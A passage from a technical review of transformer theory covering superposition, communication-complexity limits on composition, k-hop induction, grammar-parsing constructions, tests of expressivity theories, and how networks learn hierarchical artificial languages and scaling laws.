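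It is still unclear why some neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation. A network could have no more features than neurons and still store them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Finding a mixed neuron therefore doesn't prove superposition, nor does finding many neurons that each respond to one thing rule it out.

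The two accounts predict different results when researchers train the same model several times. If a network packs unrelated concepts together because they rarely coincide, many packings are about equally good, and different runs should produce different mixtures. If neurons grow by extending what they already detect, the same groupings should recur, and researchers should be able to find the concepts that connect them at earlier stages of training. Reducing the number of neurons would also help distinguish the accounts. Cammarata reports that smaller image models have broader neurons, such as one for all cars, whereas superposition predicts more mixtures of unrelated things.

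A second test is whether later neurons respond to combinations of earlier ones, as superposition requires. Under superposition, a concept can exist as a pattern across many neurons, none of which represents it alone. Cammarata looked for such a response in the circuit that had first suggested superposition and found that nothing used the combination. Researchers could search for these patterns in language models by changing groups of neurons together while leaving each neuron's reported meaning nearly intact. If this reliably altered one concept, a list of single neurons would omit part of the computation.

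Finding a rule requires a further experiment, whichever side is right about the units. Researchers could trace the circuit for capitals on half of the US states, write down a rule for how its neurons combine, and use that rule to predict the activations for the other half before running the model. They can already use a description of a neuron to predict when it will fire in new text. Predicting this from the activity of the neurons before it would show that they had found how the neurons combine, as well as which neurons are involved.

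## What proofs say transformers can and cannot compose

Tracing the neurons and heads of a trained model can show how it does a task, but only a proof can show that a transformer would fail at a task whatever its weights were. Theorists have proved that a single attention layer cannot reliably chain two lookups in long lists, while a few more layers can chain many. They have also designed, on paper, transformers that parse simple grammars. But a 2026 test of seven theories found that none fits the behaviour of trained models.

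### Simpler machines in place of transformers

A large enough network could store the answer to every possible input of a given length. Theorists therefore ask whether a model of fixed size can handle inputs of every length *n*, or how fast the model must grow as *n* increases.

Transformers are hard to analyse exactly, so theorists replace them with simpler machines. If a machine can do everything that transformers can, then a task beyond the machine is also beyond every transformer. If instead transformers can imitate the machine, then some transformer can do any task the machine can do. Many theories offer only one of these guarantees. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compare six theories of this type:

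| Theory | What replaces the transformer | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | Heads that each attend to exactly one earlier token | Word order, lookup by content | Averaging over many tokens |
| AC⁰ circuits | A fixed number of layers of "and", "or" and "not" gates | Limited depth | Averaging, the causal mask |
| TC⁰ circuits | The same, plus gates that check whether a sum exceeds a threshold | Limited depth, averaging | The causal mask, limits on communication |
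| C-RASP programs | Heads that average equally over all earlier tokens | Counting, comparing counts | Lookup by content |
| Massively parallel computation (MPC) | Machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds | Depth, limited communication | Limits on what each position computes by itself |
| Bounded attention prefix oracles (BAPO) | A text cut in two, with a short summary and a few chosen tokens passing from the first part to the second | One-way flow, limited bandwidth | Averaging, depth, limits on what each part computes by itself |

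These choices matter even for simple tasks. Suppose a model must decide whether most of the symbols in 1 1 0 1 0 are ones. A head that averages equally over the tokens gets 0.6, and an MLP only has to compare this with 0.5. Heads that each attend to a single token cannot count this way, so under the star-free and AC⁰ theories, the task is too hard for long inputs. To work out what Carla's cup contains, however, a head has to choose a position by its content, which a C-RASP program cannot do directly.

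The message-passing theory has the closest formal link to depth. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that transformers and message-passing machines can simulate each other, with the number of layers roughly proportional to the number of communication rounds. The transformers in their proof have no causal mask and can do unlimited computation at each position.

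The bandwidth theory has no such proof. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Lost in Transmission* to explain why language models fail when an answer depends on large parts of a text. In their experiments, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini succeeded at tasks that need little bandwidth and failed at fairly small versions of tasks that need a lot.

### Why one layer cannot chain two lookups

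*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) contains the best-known impossibility proof about composition. In its task, a prompt lists the mothers of *n* people ("The mother of John is Helen") and the professions of *n* people ("Helen is a doctor"), then asks for the profession of John's mother. If *g* gives a person's mother and *f* gives a person's profession, the answer is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *x* is John.

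The proof treats the layer as a conversation between three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question. All three know that the question is about John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Grace's message can be any length, so only the length of Faye's matters.

With these messages, they can calculate the output of an attention head at "John". The output is a weighted average over all tokens, so it splits into parts that depend on different people's tokens:

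$$y = \frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'}$$

*F* is the sum of the vectors that the head copies from Faye's tokens, each multiplied by its weight before normalization, and *F*′ is the sum of those weights. *G* and *X* are the corresponding sums of vectors for Grace's and Xavier's tokens. Faye can compute *F* and *F*′ from her own list and the question. For each of *H* heads, she sends *d* numbers for *F* and one for *F*′, with *p* bits each, so her message has *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. Xavier combines the parts and can then apply any function to them, so the argument holds however powerful the MLP after the attention step is.

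But Faye's message may be too short to describe her list. With *n* people and *n* possible professions there are *n*<sup>*n*</sup> possible lists, and distinguishing between them takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. If her message is shorter, at least two different lists lead to the same message. These lists disagree about someone's profession. If that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot know the right answer. The layer must therefore fail on some prompts whenever

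$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$$

If *R* is the number of bits missing, the layer gets at least a share *R* / (3*n* log₂ *n*) of random questions wrong.

In a layer with 32 heads, 128 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers, Faye's message has 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. A list of 5,000 people takes about 61,400 bits, so the theorem does not rule out success. A list of 10,000 takes about 132,900 bits, so the layer must get at least 17 per cent of questions wrong. However long the lists are, the formula never guarantees an error rate above one third.

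The error estimate also assumes that the lists are random. If nearly everyone were a doctor, Faye could describe her list in far fewer bits. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only single layers with lists that are large compared with the layer. Kozachinskiy and others later removed the assumption of limited precision, so storing the numbers more exactly would not help a small layer.

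Peng and colleagues point out that the list of mothers hardly matters in the proof, since Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. The difficulty is looking up Helen, because the token "John" does not identify her. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) isolates this difficulty with a simpler task, in which a model receives *n* bits and a number *i* and must output the *i*-th bit. One small softmax layer is enough if *i* is the last token, where the model gives its answer, but a small transformer needs two layers if *i* comes first. A single layer can thus look up something that the answering token specifies, but only the next layer can use the result as a query.

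### k-hop induction and the value of depth

The induction heads task shows what a second layer adds. The model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token that followed it. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the last token is "a" and the previous "a" was followed by "b", so the answer is "b". Two small layers can do this. In the first, each position copies the token before it. In the second, the last position attends to the most recent position that copied an "a" and outputs the token there. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses the same kind of communication argument to prove that a single layer would have to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

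*k*-hop induction repeats the step *k* times. In the example, the first hop leads to the "b" after the previous "a". The "b" before that one has "c" after it, so the answer after two hops is "c". It seems that *k* hops should take about *k* layers, but in their paper on logarithmic depth, Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough. The reason is that all positions can work at once:

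1. After two layers, every position holds the destination of one hop from there.
2. In the third layer, each position attends to its destination and copies the destination stored there, which is two hops away.
3. Each further layer repeats this and doubles the distance, to four hops, then eight, then sixteen.

Training can find this solution. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 100 tokens with up to 16 hops. Four-layer models could do up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models all 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the steps of the proof. Recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, cannot use this shortcut and need at least *k* layers unless their width grows steeply with the length of the text.

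The shortcut depends on the order of the text. In *k*-hop induction, every hop leads backwards, so no position has to wait for information that comes later. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a composition task in which most steps also require part of the question, and the question comes last. The causal mask then stops earlier positions from working ahead. They proved that a transformer with *L* layers fails to compose *L* functions whenever

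$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

With one more layer, a model can do the task even if its size grows only as a power of log *n*. Without a causal mask, about log *L* layers are enough. This may help explain why repeating a prompt, which partly gets around the mask, improves answers. A single-layer model can also succeed if it writes out each intermediate result as a new token.

This was the first such proof for several layers that did not rely on an unproved conjecture, but it does not limit any real model. For 32 heads with 128 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, *Hdp* is 2¹⁶. With two layers, the right-hand side reaches this value only at *n* = 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with more than 1,200 digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore treats the bound as a conceptual guide rather than a prediction about language models. Kozachinskiy and colleagues add that nobody has proved such a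 bound for several layers with unlimited precision.

Other results for many layers do rely on conjectures. Peng and colleagues note that a computer could calculate any fixed transformer's output using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Most complexity theorists believe that this is too little memory to decide whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can reliably solve this problem for inputs of every length without writing out intermediate steps.

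### A transformer that parses simple grammars

Unlike an impossibility proof, *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that can compose words in a class of artificial languages. Each language has a context-free grammar, whose rules replace one symbol with a sequence of others until only words are left. In these grammars, every word is the same number of steps *d* from the start symbol, no symbol can contain itself, and each symbol always splits into the same number of parts.

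For example, a sentence might consist of a noun phrase, a verb phrase and another noun phrase. A noun phrase consists of an article and a noun, and a verb phrase of a single verb. Articles, nouns and verbs are then replaced by words, so the depth is 3. Given "The dog bites the", the transformer would work as follows:

1. In the first block, which consists of an attention step and an MLP, the MLP looks up the category of each word, such as "noun" for "dog".
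2. In the second block, a head gathers the categories of "The" and "dog". The MLP matches them to the rule for noun phrases and writes "noun phrase" to the stream.
3. The third block would combine three phrases into a sentence, but the last phrase is incomplete.
4. Further feed-forward layers work back down the tree. The sentence still needs a noun phrase, that phrase already has an article, and so the next word must be a noun.

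The heads in this design attend by position alone, which works because the shape of the tree determines which positions belong together. The MLPs act as lookup tables for the rules, and the residual stream keeps the lower levels available for later blocks.

Nandakumar and colleagues proved that *d* blocks followed by 5*d* + 7 feed-forward layers are always enough. Each block needs *c* heads, where *c* is the number of possible tree shapes. Each of the later feed-forward layers needs at most

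$$4cBM^2$$

neurons, where *B* is the largest number of parts in any rule and *M* is the largest number of rules at any level. With one tree shape, three parts and 100 rules, this is 120,000 neurons. Doubling the number of rules quadruples it.

The number of layers compares well with earlier designs. In one of them, it grew with sentence length, which can grow exponentially with the depth of the grammar. For instance, if every symbol has three parts, a sentence of depth 4 has 81 words.

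The design's main weakness is that it reserves a separate head in every block for each tree shape, and the number of shapes grows rapidly with depth. If the start symbol has three parts and all other symbols have two or three, in any combination, there are 8 shapes at depth 2, 1,728 at depth 3 and about 6.6 billion at depth 4. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not give tight bounds for real collections of text.

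The proof also covers only part of what a language model does. The transformer must give almost no probability to words that the grammar forbids, but its probabilities for the permitted words need not reflect how likely they are. After "The dog bites the", it could give "moon" as much probability as "man". Each grammatical state also has its own neurons, without superposition, and the proof does not show that training would produce such a design.

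### Seven theories against trained models

Altabaa and colleagues tested whether such theories predict what models can do in practice. They added a seventh theory to the six in the table. It is about learnability, and measures how sensitive a task's answer is to small changes in the input. They chose 19 tasks, including counting symbols, looking up items in a list, matching brackets, adding binary numbers and finding paths in a graph. For each theory and task, they worked out whether the theory implies the task is easy or hard, and proved new results where the answer wasn't already known.

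They then ran three experiments. In one, they trained four-layer transformers separately on each task and input size, with up to 65,536 examples and inputs of size up to 256. In another, they trained models on inputs of size up to 32 and tested them on inputs up to eight times as long, with 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. Finally, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. A task counted as easy if a model reached 90 per cent accuracy at the largest size, for most tasks after correcting for guessing. The table shows how often each theory was right:

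| Theory | Trained on each task (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

No theory predicted every result correctly. The pretrained models solved only two of the 17 tasks at the largest size, so predicting "hard" every time would have been right 15 times, more often than any theory. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved most of the tasks. The proofs lead us to expect an improvement, since written steps give a model extra rounds of computation.

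In the experiment with models trained on each task, predictions of "hard" were right in 34 of 40 cases, but predictions of "easy" were right in only 47 of 83. This is partly because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard. But a valid proof that a task is too hard applies to any weights that training finds, whereas a prediction of "easy" may rely on weights that training never finds. When the prediction is based on TC⁰ circuits, "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out, because these circuits can do things that transformers cannot.

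### Majority, parity and hops

The theories disagree about how hard it is for a transformer to decide whether most symbols are ones. The star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO theories predict that this task is hard, but small transformers learned it and could also do it on longer inputs. All three theories assume hard attention, which picks out particular tokens and cannot average over the whole text. In the BAPO theory, a summary could carry a count from one part of the text to the next. However, the theory limits the summary to a fixed number of bits, and counting *n* symbols takes about log₂ *n* bits. For 256 symbols, that is only about 8 bits, which a real residual stream can easily carry.

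Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. Four theories correctly predict that it is hard for transformers, but the expressivity limits in three of them do not seem to be why transformers fail at it. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, showed that one attention layer without MLPs can compute the parity of *k* bits with *k* heads but not with fewer, however wide or precise the heads are. Multiplying out the softmax denominators gives a sum of terms with one factor per head. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so with fewer heads than bits, every term is independent of at least one bit. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the term, so every term cancels in a sum over all inputs where the sign depends on the parity.

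MLPs remove this limit for inputs of a fixed length. One head can average eight bits, and a few neurons can then map each of the nine possible averages to "odd" or "even". But training did not find a solution when Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on eight-bit strings. Accuracy stayed between 50 and 59 per cent even on the training examples, although only 256 such strings exist.

The sensitivity theory offers a better explanation. Flipping any input bit changes the parity, so parity is as sensitive to its input as a function can be. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that when sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, small changes to a successful model's weights ruin its performance. Good solutions are therefore isolated, and training is unlikely to reach them. But the theory covers only tasks with random bits as input, and it wrongly predicts that binary addition is easy.

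C-RASP is the only theory that predicts *k*-hop induction is hard. It predicts this even for a single hop, because its heads cannot select positions by content. Small transformers learned one hop and could do it on longer inputs. With two hops they succeeded only on strings of eight symbols, and with three hops they always failed, although all the other applicable theories predict that these tasks are easy. C-RASP's prediction therefore fits the results for two and three hops but not for one.

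The failures also seem to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which four layers were enough for four hops, but the training differed. Sanford and colleagues scored answers at every position and mixed tasks with different numbers of hops, while Altabaa and colleagues scored only the last position. Nobody has tested whether this explains the conflicting results, but a similar change mattered in another of the 19 tasks. Small transformers learned to detect whether a graph contains a given connection when they received feedback on every connection, but could not learn it from feedback on the final answer alone.

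Which position encoding works depends on the task. Relative encodings worked for one hop on longer inputs, but for matching brackets of unlimited depth, the only model that succeeded had no position encoding. None of the theories explains such differences. The choice also matters for natural language, because it affects how quickly a model rebuilds split words.

### From symbols to meanings

Understanding a sentence can require the kind of composition that these proofs describe. Peng and colleagues give the example of a text in which "it" refers to "this deficiency", which refers to a problem in the previous sentence. But a reader of that text chooses among only a handful of candidates, while the bound for one layer applies only to lists of thousands. The communication bound therefore cannot explain why a language model confuses who prepared the food with who ate it in a text with just two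 people.

When a transformer can do a task, it can usually do it in more than one way. For example, it can follow hops one at a time or double the number of hops covered in each layer, and both methods give the same answers. The experiments on two-step relations likewise found signs of both a stepwise and a direct route in the same models. An expressivity proof is consistent with either route, so predicting which one a model learns would require a theory of training.

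The proofs also work with symbols that have no meaning. If we replaced every word in the grammar with a nonsense syllable, the same transformer would parse it just as well. In the grammar, "dog" and "man" are both nouns, but a language model also has to represent that dogs bark and men talk. We could add an idiom such as "break a leg" to the lookup table as an extra rule, but the proof doesn't specify what a model should write to the residual stream for it.

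The proofs suggest at most part of a mechanism for recognizing themes. In the text about the mill, the school and the grocer, an attention head that averages over the sentences could collect signs of decline, much as it can count ones. But earlier layers would first have to recognize a closed mill and a half-empty school as signs of the same thing. The theories don't explain that step, because their inputs are already labelled as ones and zeros.

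## Learning levels of abstraction from artificial grammars

Nandakumar and colleagues showed that a transformer can parse a simple grammar, but they put the rules into its weights themselves. A language model has to discover such rules from text that has no labels for which tokens belong together or what they form. The most developed theory of this process comes from a group of physicists who, since 2023, have calculated how many examples a network needs to learn each level of an artificial grammar. They propose that a network groups strings of tokens that occur in the same contexts, represents the strings in each group the same way, and then repeats the process with those representations.

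### A grammar with random rules

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a method of generating artificial languages. Each language has *L* levels of hidden symbols above its tokens, and each level has its own vocabulary of *v* symbols. Every hidden symbol has *m* rules, each of which replaces it with a string of *s* symbols from the level below. The method picks the rules at random and then keeps them fixed. It never gives two symbols the same string, so every legal string can come from only one symbol.

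The table shows a small language of this kind, with *v* = 3, *m* = 2, *s* = 2 and *L* = 2. Its tokens are x, y and z.

| Top symbol | Becomes | Middle symbol | Becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A B or C C | A | x y or z z |
| Q | B A or A C | B | y x or x z |
| R | B B or C A | C | y y or z x |

To generate a sentence, one starts with P, Q or R and applies randomly chosen rules until only tokens remain. P might become A B, and A B might become "x y y x". Of the 81 possible four-token strings, 24 are sentences in the language. A learner receives only the sentences, so it has to infer the latent symbols A, B and C.

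### Interchangeable strings

In this language, "x y" and "z z" both come from A, so replacing one with the other always gives another legal sentence. Cagnetta and colleagues call such strings synonyms. The rest of the sentence depends on A but not on which of its two strings appears, so both strings have the same correlations with everything around them. For example, we can calculate how often each token comes third, given the first two:

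| First two tokens | x third | y third | z third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x y" or "z z" (from A) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| "y x" or "x z" (from B) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| "y y" or "z x" (from C) | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A learner that counted which tokens follow each pair could therefore sort the six legal pairs into three groups, which are the latent symbols. It could then give each group an arbitrary label, rewrite every sentence as a shorter string of labels, and look for synonyms in these strings.

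The signal exists only because some pairs are illegal. With three rules per symbol, all nine pairs would be legal, every string of tokens would be equally likely, and the first pair would not help predict the third token. One can also design rules that remove the correlations between synonyms and what the network has to predict. Learning is then essentially impossible, according to *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024), because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the input.

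### How many examples each level takes

In a small sample, chance fluctuations hide the correlations. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, calculated when the correlations that reveal the symbols of level ℓ become stronger than the noise in *P* examples:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt{v^3 m^{\ell+3}}}}_{\text{correlation}} > \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt{v^2 m P}}}_{\text{noise}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > v\,m^{\ell+2}$$

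The exponent is the number of rules between the string and the token it helps to predict. Suppose the learner already knows the symbols of level ℓ − 1 and must group pairs of them. The path from a pair to a nearby token goes up through the rule that produced the pair, across the rule of their common ancestor, and down through ℓ more rules, for a total of ℓ + 2. Each rule weakens the correlation by mixing *m* equally likely alternatives, so each multiplies the number of examples the learner needs by *m*.

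Take a language with *v* = 16, *m* = 4, *s* = 2 and *L* = 4. Its sentences have 16 tokens, and 64 of the 256 possible pairs at each level are legal. There are about 17 billion different sentences. Leaving out constants, the theory gives these numbers of examples:

| Level | Tokens under each symbol | With rules shared across positions, *v m*<sup>ℓ+2</sup> | Without sharing, *v m*<sup>2ℓ+1</sup> |
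|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,384 | 262,144 |

The two columns apply to different networks. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks and transformers to predict the last token of each sentence. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so a rule it learns in one place works everywhere. The convolutional networks' progress matched the first law. The transformers followed the second, as if they had to relate the last token to distant pairs of raw tokens. In that case, the path between them crosses ℓ rules on each side and one at the top.

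The researchers tested this explanation by removing the weight sharing from a convolutional network. From the third step of learning onward, its loss fell about as slowly as a transformer's.

Even under the steeper law, a model needs far fewer examples than it would to memorize whole sentences. In this example, each additional level doubles the sentence length and multiplies the examples needed by 4 or 16, while the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length.

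In experiments, transformers learn the levels in order, from the bottom up. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, found that a transformer's loss falls in steps as the training set grows. When they shortened the context, the loss stopped falling once the model had learned the levels that fit inside the shorter context.

In the 2025 study, Cagnetta and colleagues also tested how the transformers' internal representations responded to two kinds of change in a sentence. They either replaced a hidden symbol and everything below it, or kept the symbol and chose another of its rules. Both changes alter the tokens. During training, the last layer's vector became sensitive to replaced symbols one level at a time. Sensitivity to the choice of rule also appeared at each step, but then largely disappeared. The vector came to represent the symbol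 regardless of which tokens expressed it, which is close to what we mean by a concept.

Favero and colleagues saw a similar progression in natural text when they trained a 165-million-parameter language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. After 100 million training tokens, the model produced unconnected words. After a billion, it put words together plausibly but did not form coherent sentences. After ten billion, its text stayed coherent over longer passages. This fits the theory, but also any other account in which distant relationships are harder to learn than close ones.

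### Learning from labels

The order of learning changes if each sentence comes with a label that gives its top symbol. In the original 2023 study, deep networks needed about *m*<sup>*L*</sup> examples per label. With 16 labels, that is 16 × 256 = 4,096 in our example. The bottom level is the hardest to learn, because *L* rules separate a pair of tokens from the label. A network with enough data for that level also has enough for the others, and Cagnetta and colleagues found that the networks did learn all the levels together. Networks with a single hidden layer needed to train on a large share of all possible inputs.

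These results rest on the assumption that networks learn a correlation as soon as there is enough data to detect it. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a proof for one case. It shows that a deep convolutional network can learn these languages from labels with about *m*<sup>(1+o(1))*L*</sup> examples, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The training procedure adjusts one layer at a time, starting at the tokens.

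Ren and colleagues identify three conditions that let such training work:

1. The label correlates with the low-level parts of the input, so the first layer has something to learn before the others have learned anything.
2. The signal is clean enough that a lower layer does not overfit structure that belongs to a higher one.
3. The features a layer learns are distinct enough for the next layer to build on.

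The network in the proof has one layer for each level and groups tokens into strings of the correct length *s*, so its designers must know the shape of the tree in advance. The result does not cover transformers or learning from unlabelled text.

### Predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens

When a network learns from tokens, higher levels cost more because the target stays at the bottom of the tree. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, studied what happens if the target moves up as well. Their clustering algorithm works as follows:

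1. For each legal string, count which symbols occur in a neighbouring string with the same grandparent.
2. Put strings with similar counts in the same cluster.
3. Replace each string in the data with the label of its cluster.
4. Repeat on the shortened sentences.

In the second round, the algorithm predicts cluster labels from other cluster labels. The path between them crosses three rules, as it did between tokens. Each level therefore still needs about *v m*³ examples, and the same examples can be used for every level.

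The proof makes this precise. Each of the *vm* legal strings occurs about *P*/(*vm*) times, so chance shifts its measured frequencies by about √(*vm*/*P*). The frequencies for strings with different parents differ by about 1/*m*. The clusters separate when the chance error is smaller:

$$\sqrt{\frac{vm}{P}} < \frac{1}{m} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > v\,m^3$$

In our example, about 1,024 sentences would be enough to learn all three levels by latent prediction. Its advantage over token prediction grows with depth. In a language with ten levels and the same vocabulary and rules, learning the ninth level by token prediction would take about 67 million examples, even with rules shared across positions. Latent prediction would still take about 1,024, apart from constants and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the depth.

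The theorem requires that some strings be illegal, that all legal strings be about equally common, that different parents have clearly different surroundings, and that the clustering method tolerate small errors. Korchinski and colleagues expect random rules to meet the conditions on string frequency and surroundings when the vocabulary is large, although their argument about surroundings is partly heuristic. The algorithm stops below the top level because nothing outside the sentence correlates with the top symbol. Without labels, no method can tell which strings share that symbol.

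They then measured how the number of examples grows with *m* for three learners. An exponent of 3 would confirm the prediction.

| Learner | Measured exponent |
|---|---|
| Clustering algorithm | 3.1 ± 0.3 |
| Stack of small networks that predict and cluster | 2.9 (+0.4, −0.3) |
| data2vec | 2.8 (+0.3, −0.4) |

The stacked networks had to find the number of clusters themselves, and they needed about the same number of examples for languages with three to seven levels.

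The third learner, data2vec, dates from 2022 and was not designed around grammars. A student network receives a sentence with some tokens masked, while a teacher network, which is a slowly updated copy of the student, receives the whole sentence. The student learns to predict the teacher's internal vectors at the masked positions. At first, these vectors mainly carry information about tokens. Once the student represents level 1 symbols, the teacher's vectors come to represent those symbols too, so they become part of the student's next target. Swapping synonyms confirmed that the student represented them similarly at each level below the top.

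Korchinski and colleagues also trained the same transformer to predict the masked tokens themselves. With four levels, the number of examples it needed grew as *m*⁵, so the difference came from the target, not the architecture. The 2025 study's formula for transformers gives *m*⁷ instead, which complicates the earlier comparison with convolutional networks. Unlike the transformers in that study, this one had MLPs and predicted tokens at any position, not just the last. Either difference could have helped it reuse rules across positions. The newer result comes from one training run per setting.

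Large language models train on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, which Korchinski and colleagues estimate is more than 100,000 times what a child encounters. They suggest that training models to predict tokens may be part of the reason models need so much more data. They have not tested this on natural text, but propose comparing data2vec with an ordinary language model of the same design on training sets of different sizes.

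### When levels do not come in order

Hierarchical data does not always lead to learning in steps. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained small transformers to predict the last of four tokens generated by a different artificial grammar. In this grammar, any symbol can become any pair, but random weights make some pairs much more likely. Each symbol in a dense grammar uses many pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the vocabulary size *V*. In sparse grammars, a few pairs account for nearly all cases.

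With a dense grammar, the transformers first learned to use the third token, which shares a parent with the fourth. This took a number of training steps proportional to *V*. The loss then stayed level until training had lasted roughly a thousand times as long (with *V* = 48), when the models began to use the first two tokens. This second stage took time proportional to *V*³.

With a sparse grammar, the models learned to use all three tokens at once, in time proportional to about √*V*. The second stage disappeared even though the first two tokens were relatively more informative than in the dense grammar.

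Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the exponents 1 and ½ for a linear model trained with Adam, a common method of updating weights. They have not explained the exponent 3 and do not know whether the correlation mechanism of the Random Hierarchy Model produces it. Their trees have only two levels, but if a few patterns account for most uses of each category in a natural language, a model might learn neighbouring levels of abstraction together.

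### Why long texts need the hidden levels

*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a text a model must keep available to continue it correctly. In one of the paper's languages, the root of a tree has a random colour, and every other node takes a random colour different from its parent's. The text consists of the colours in the bottom row. A text generated by a model is valid if some colouring of the nodes above the bottom row could have produced it.

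Gaitonde and colleagues replaced the transformer with the best possible predictor that uses only a limited stretch of preceding text as its context. They proved that if each node has enough children relative to the number of colours, such a predictor almost always produces an invalid text once the text is much longer than its context. Each passage can be valid by itself even though the text as a whole is not. The context has to grow in proportion to the text to avoid this.

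A model that writes intermediate notes needs far less. The researchers proved that it can generate the language exactly with a working memory proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, or roughly a few bits for each level of the tree. Transformers trained with and without notes behaved much as predicted on texts of up to several thousand tokens.

A compact record of the hidden levels can therefore replace a very long stretch of raw text, which is a reason for a model to form abstract representations. But the training data included both the notes and punctuation marking where each subtree ended, so the experiments do not show that a model would find the subtrees or invent the notes by itself.

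### A prediction for natural text

Cagnetta and Wyart had conjectured in 2024 that the link between correlations and usable context also holds for real languages, and supported it with small models trained on characters from Shakespeare and Wikipedia. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this idea into a numerical prediction of how fast a language model improves with more data. It uses two properties of a text collection:

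- Correlations between two tokens weaken with the distance *n* between them, in proportion to *n*<sup>−β</sup>.
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous *n* tokens, approaches its minimum *H*<sub>∞</sub> in proportion to *n*<sup>−γ</sup>.

Noise in a training set of *P* tokens shrinks in proportion to *P*<sup>−1/2</sup>. The model can use context only up to the distance *n*\* at which correlations sink into this noise, and its remaining error depends on what it misses beyond that distance:

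$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}, \qquad \text{loss} - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

They measured β and γ for two collections, TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). The last column is calculated from the predicted exponent.

| Collection | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Fall in excess loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
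| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

The losses of GPT-2-style and Llama-style models trained from scratch fell at rates consistent with these predictions. Loss curves for different context lengths also merged into approximately one curve after rescaling with the same β and γ. By this formula, doubling the usable context in TinyStories takes about 3.4 times as much text.

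This is a rare case of a theory predicting a number for real language models without fitting it to the learning curve in question. The prediction still depends partly on trained models. Nobody can count all long contexts directly, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

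The support for the grammar theory is indirect, because the formula contains no hidden symbols. It assumes only that a model quickly learns to use whatever context its data makes usable, which Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Forming hidden symbols would explain how deep networks do this, since a model that only counted strings would need exponentially more data as the context grew. But the loss curves cannot show whether the models formed such symbols. The usable context in these experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, enough for syntax and a few sentences but not for the theme of a long text.

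### What the artificial languages leave out

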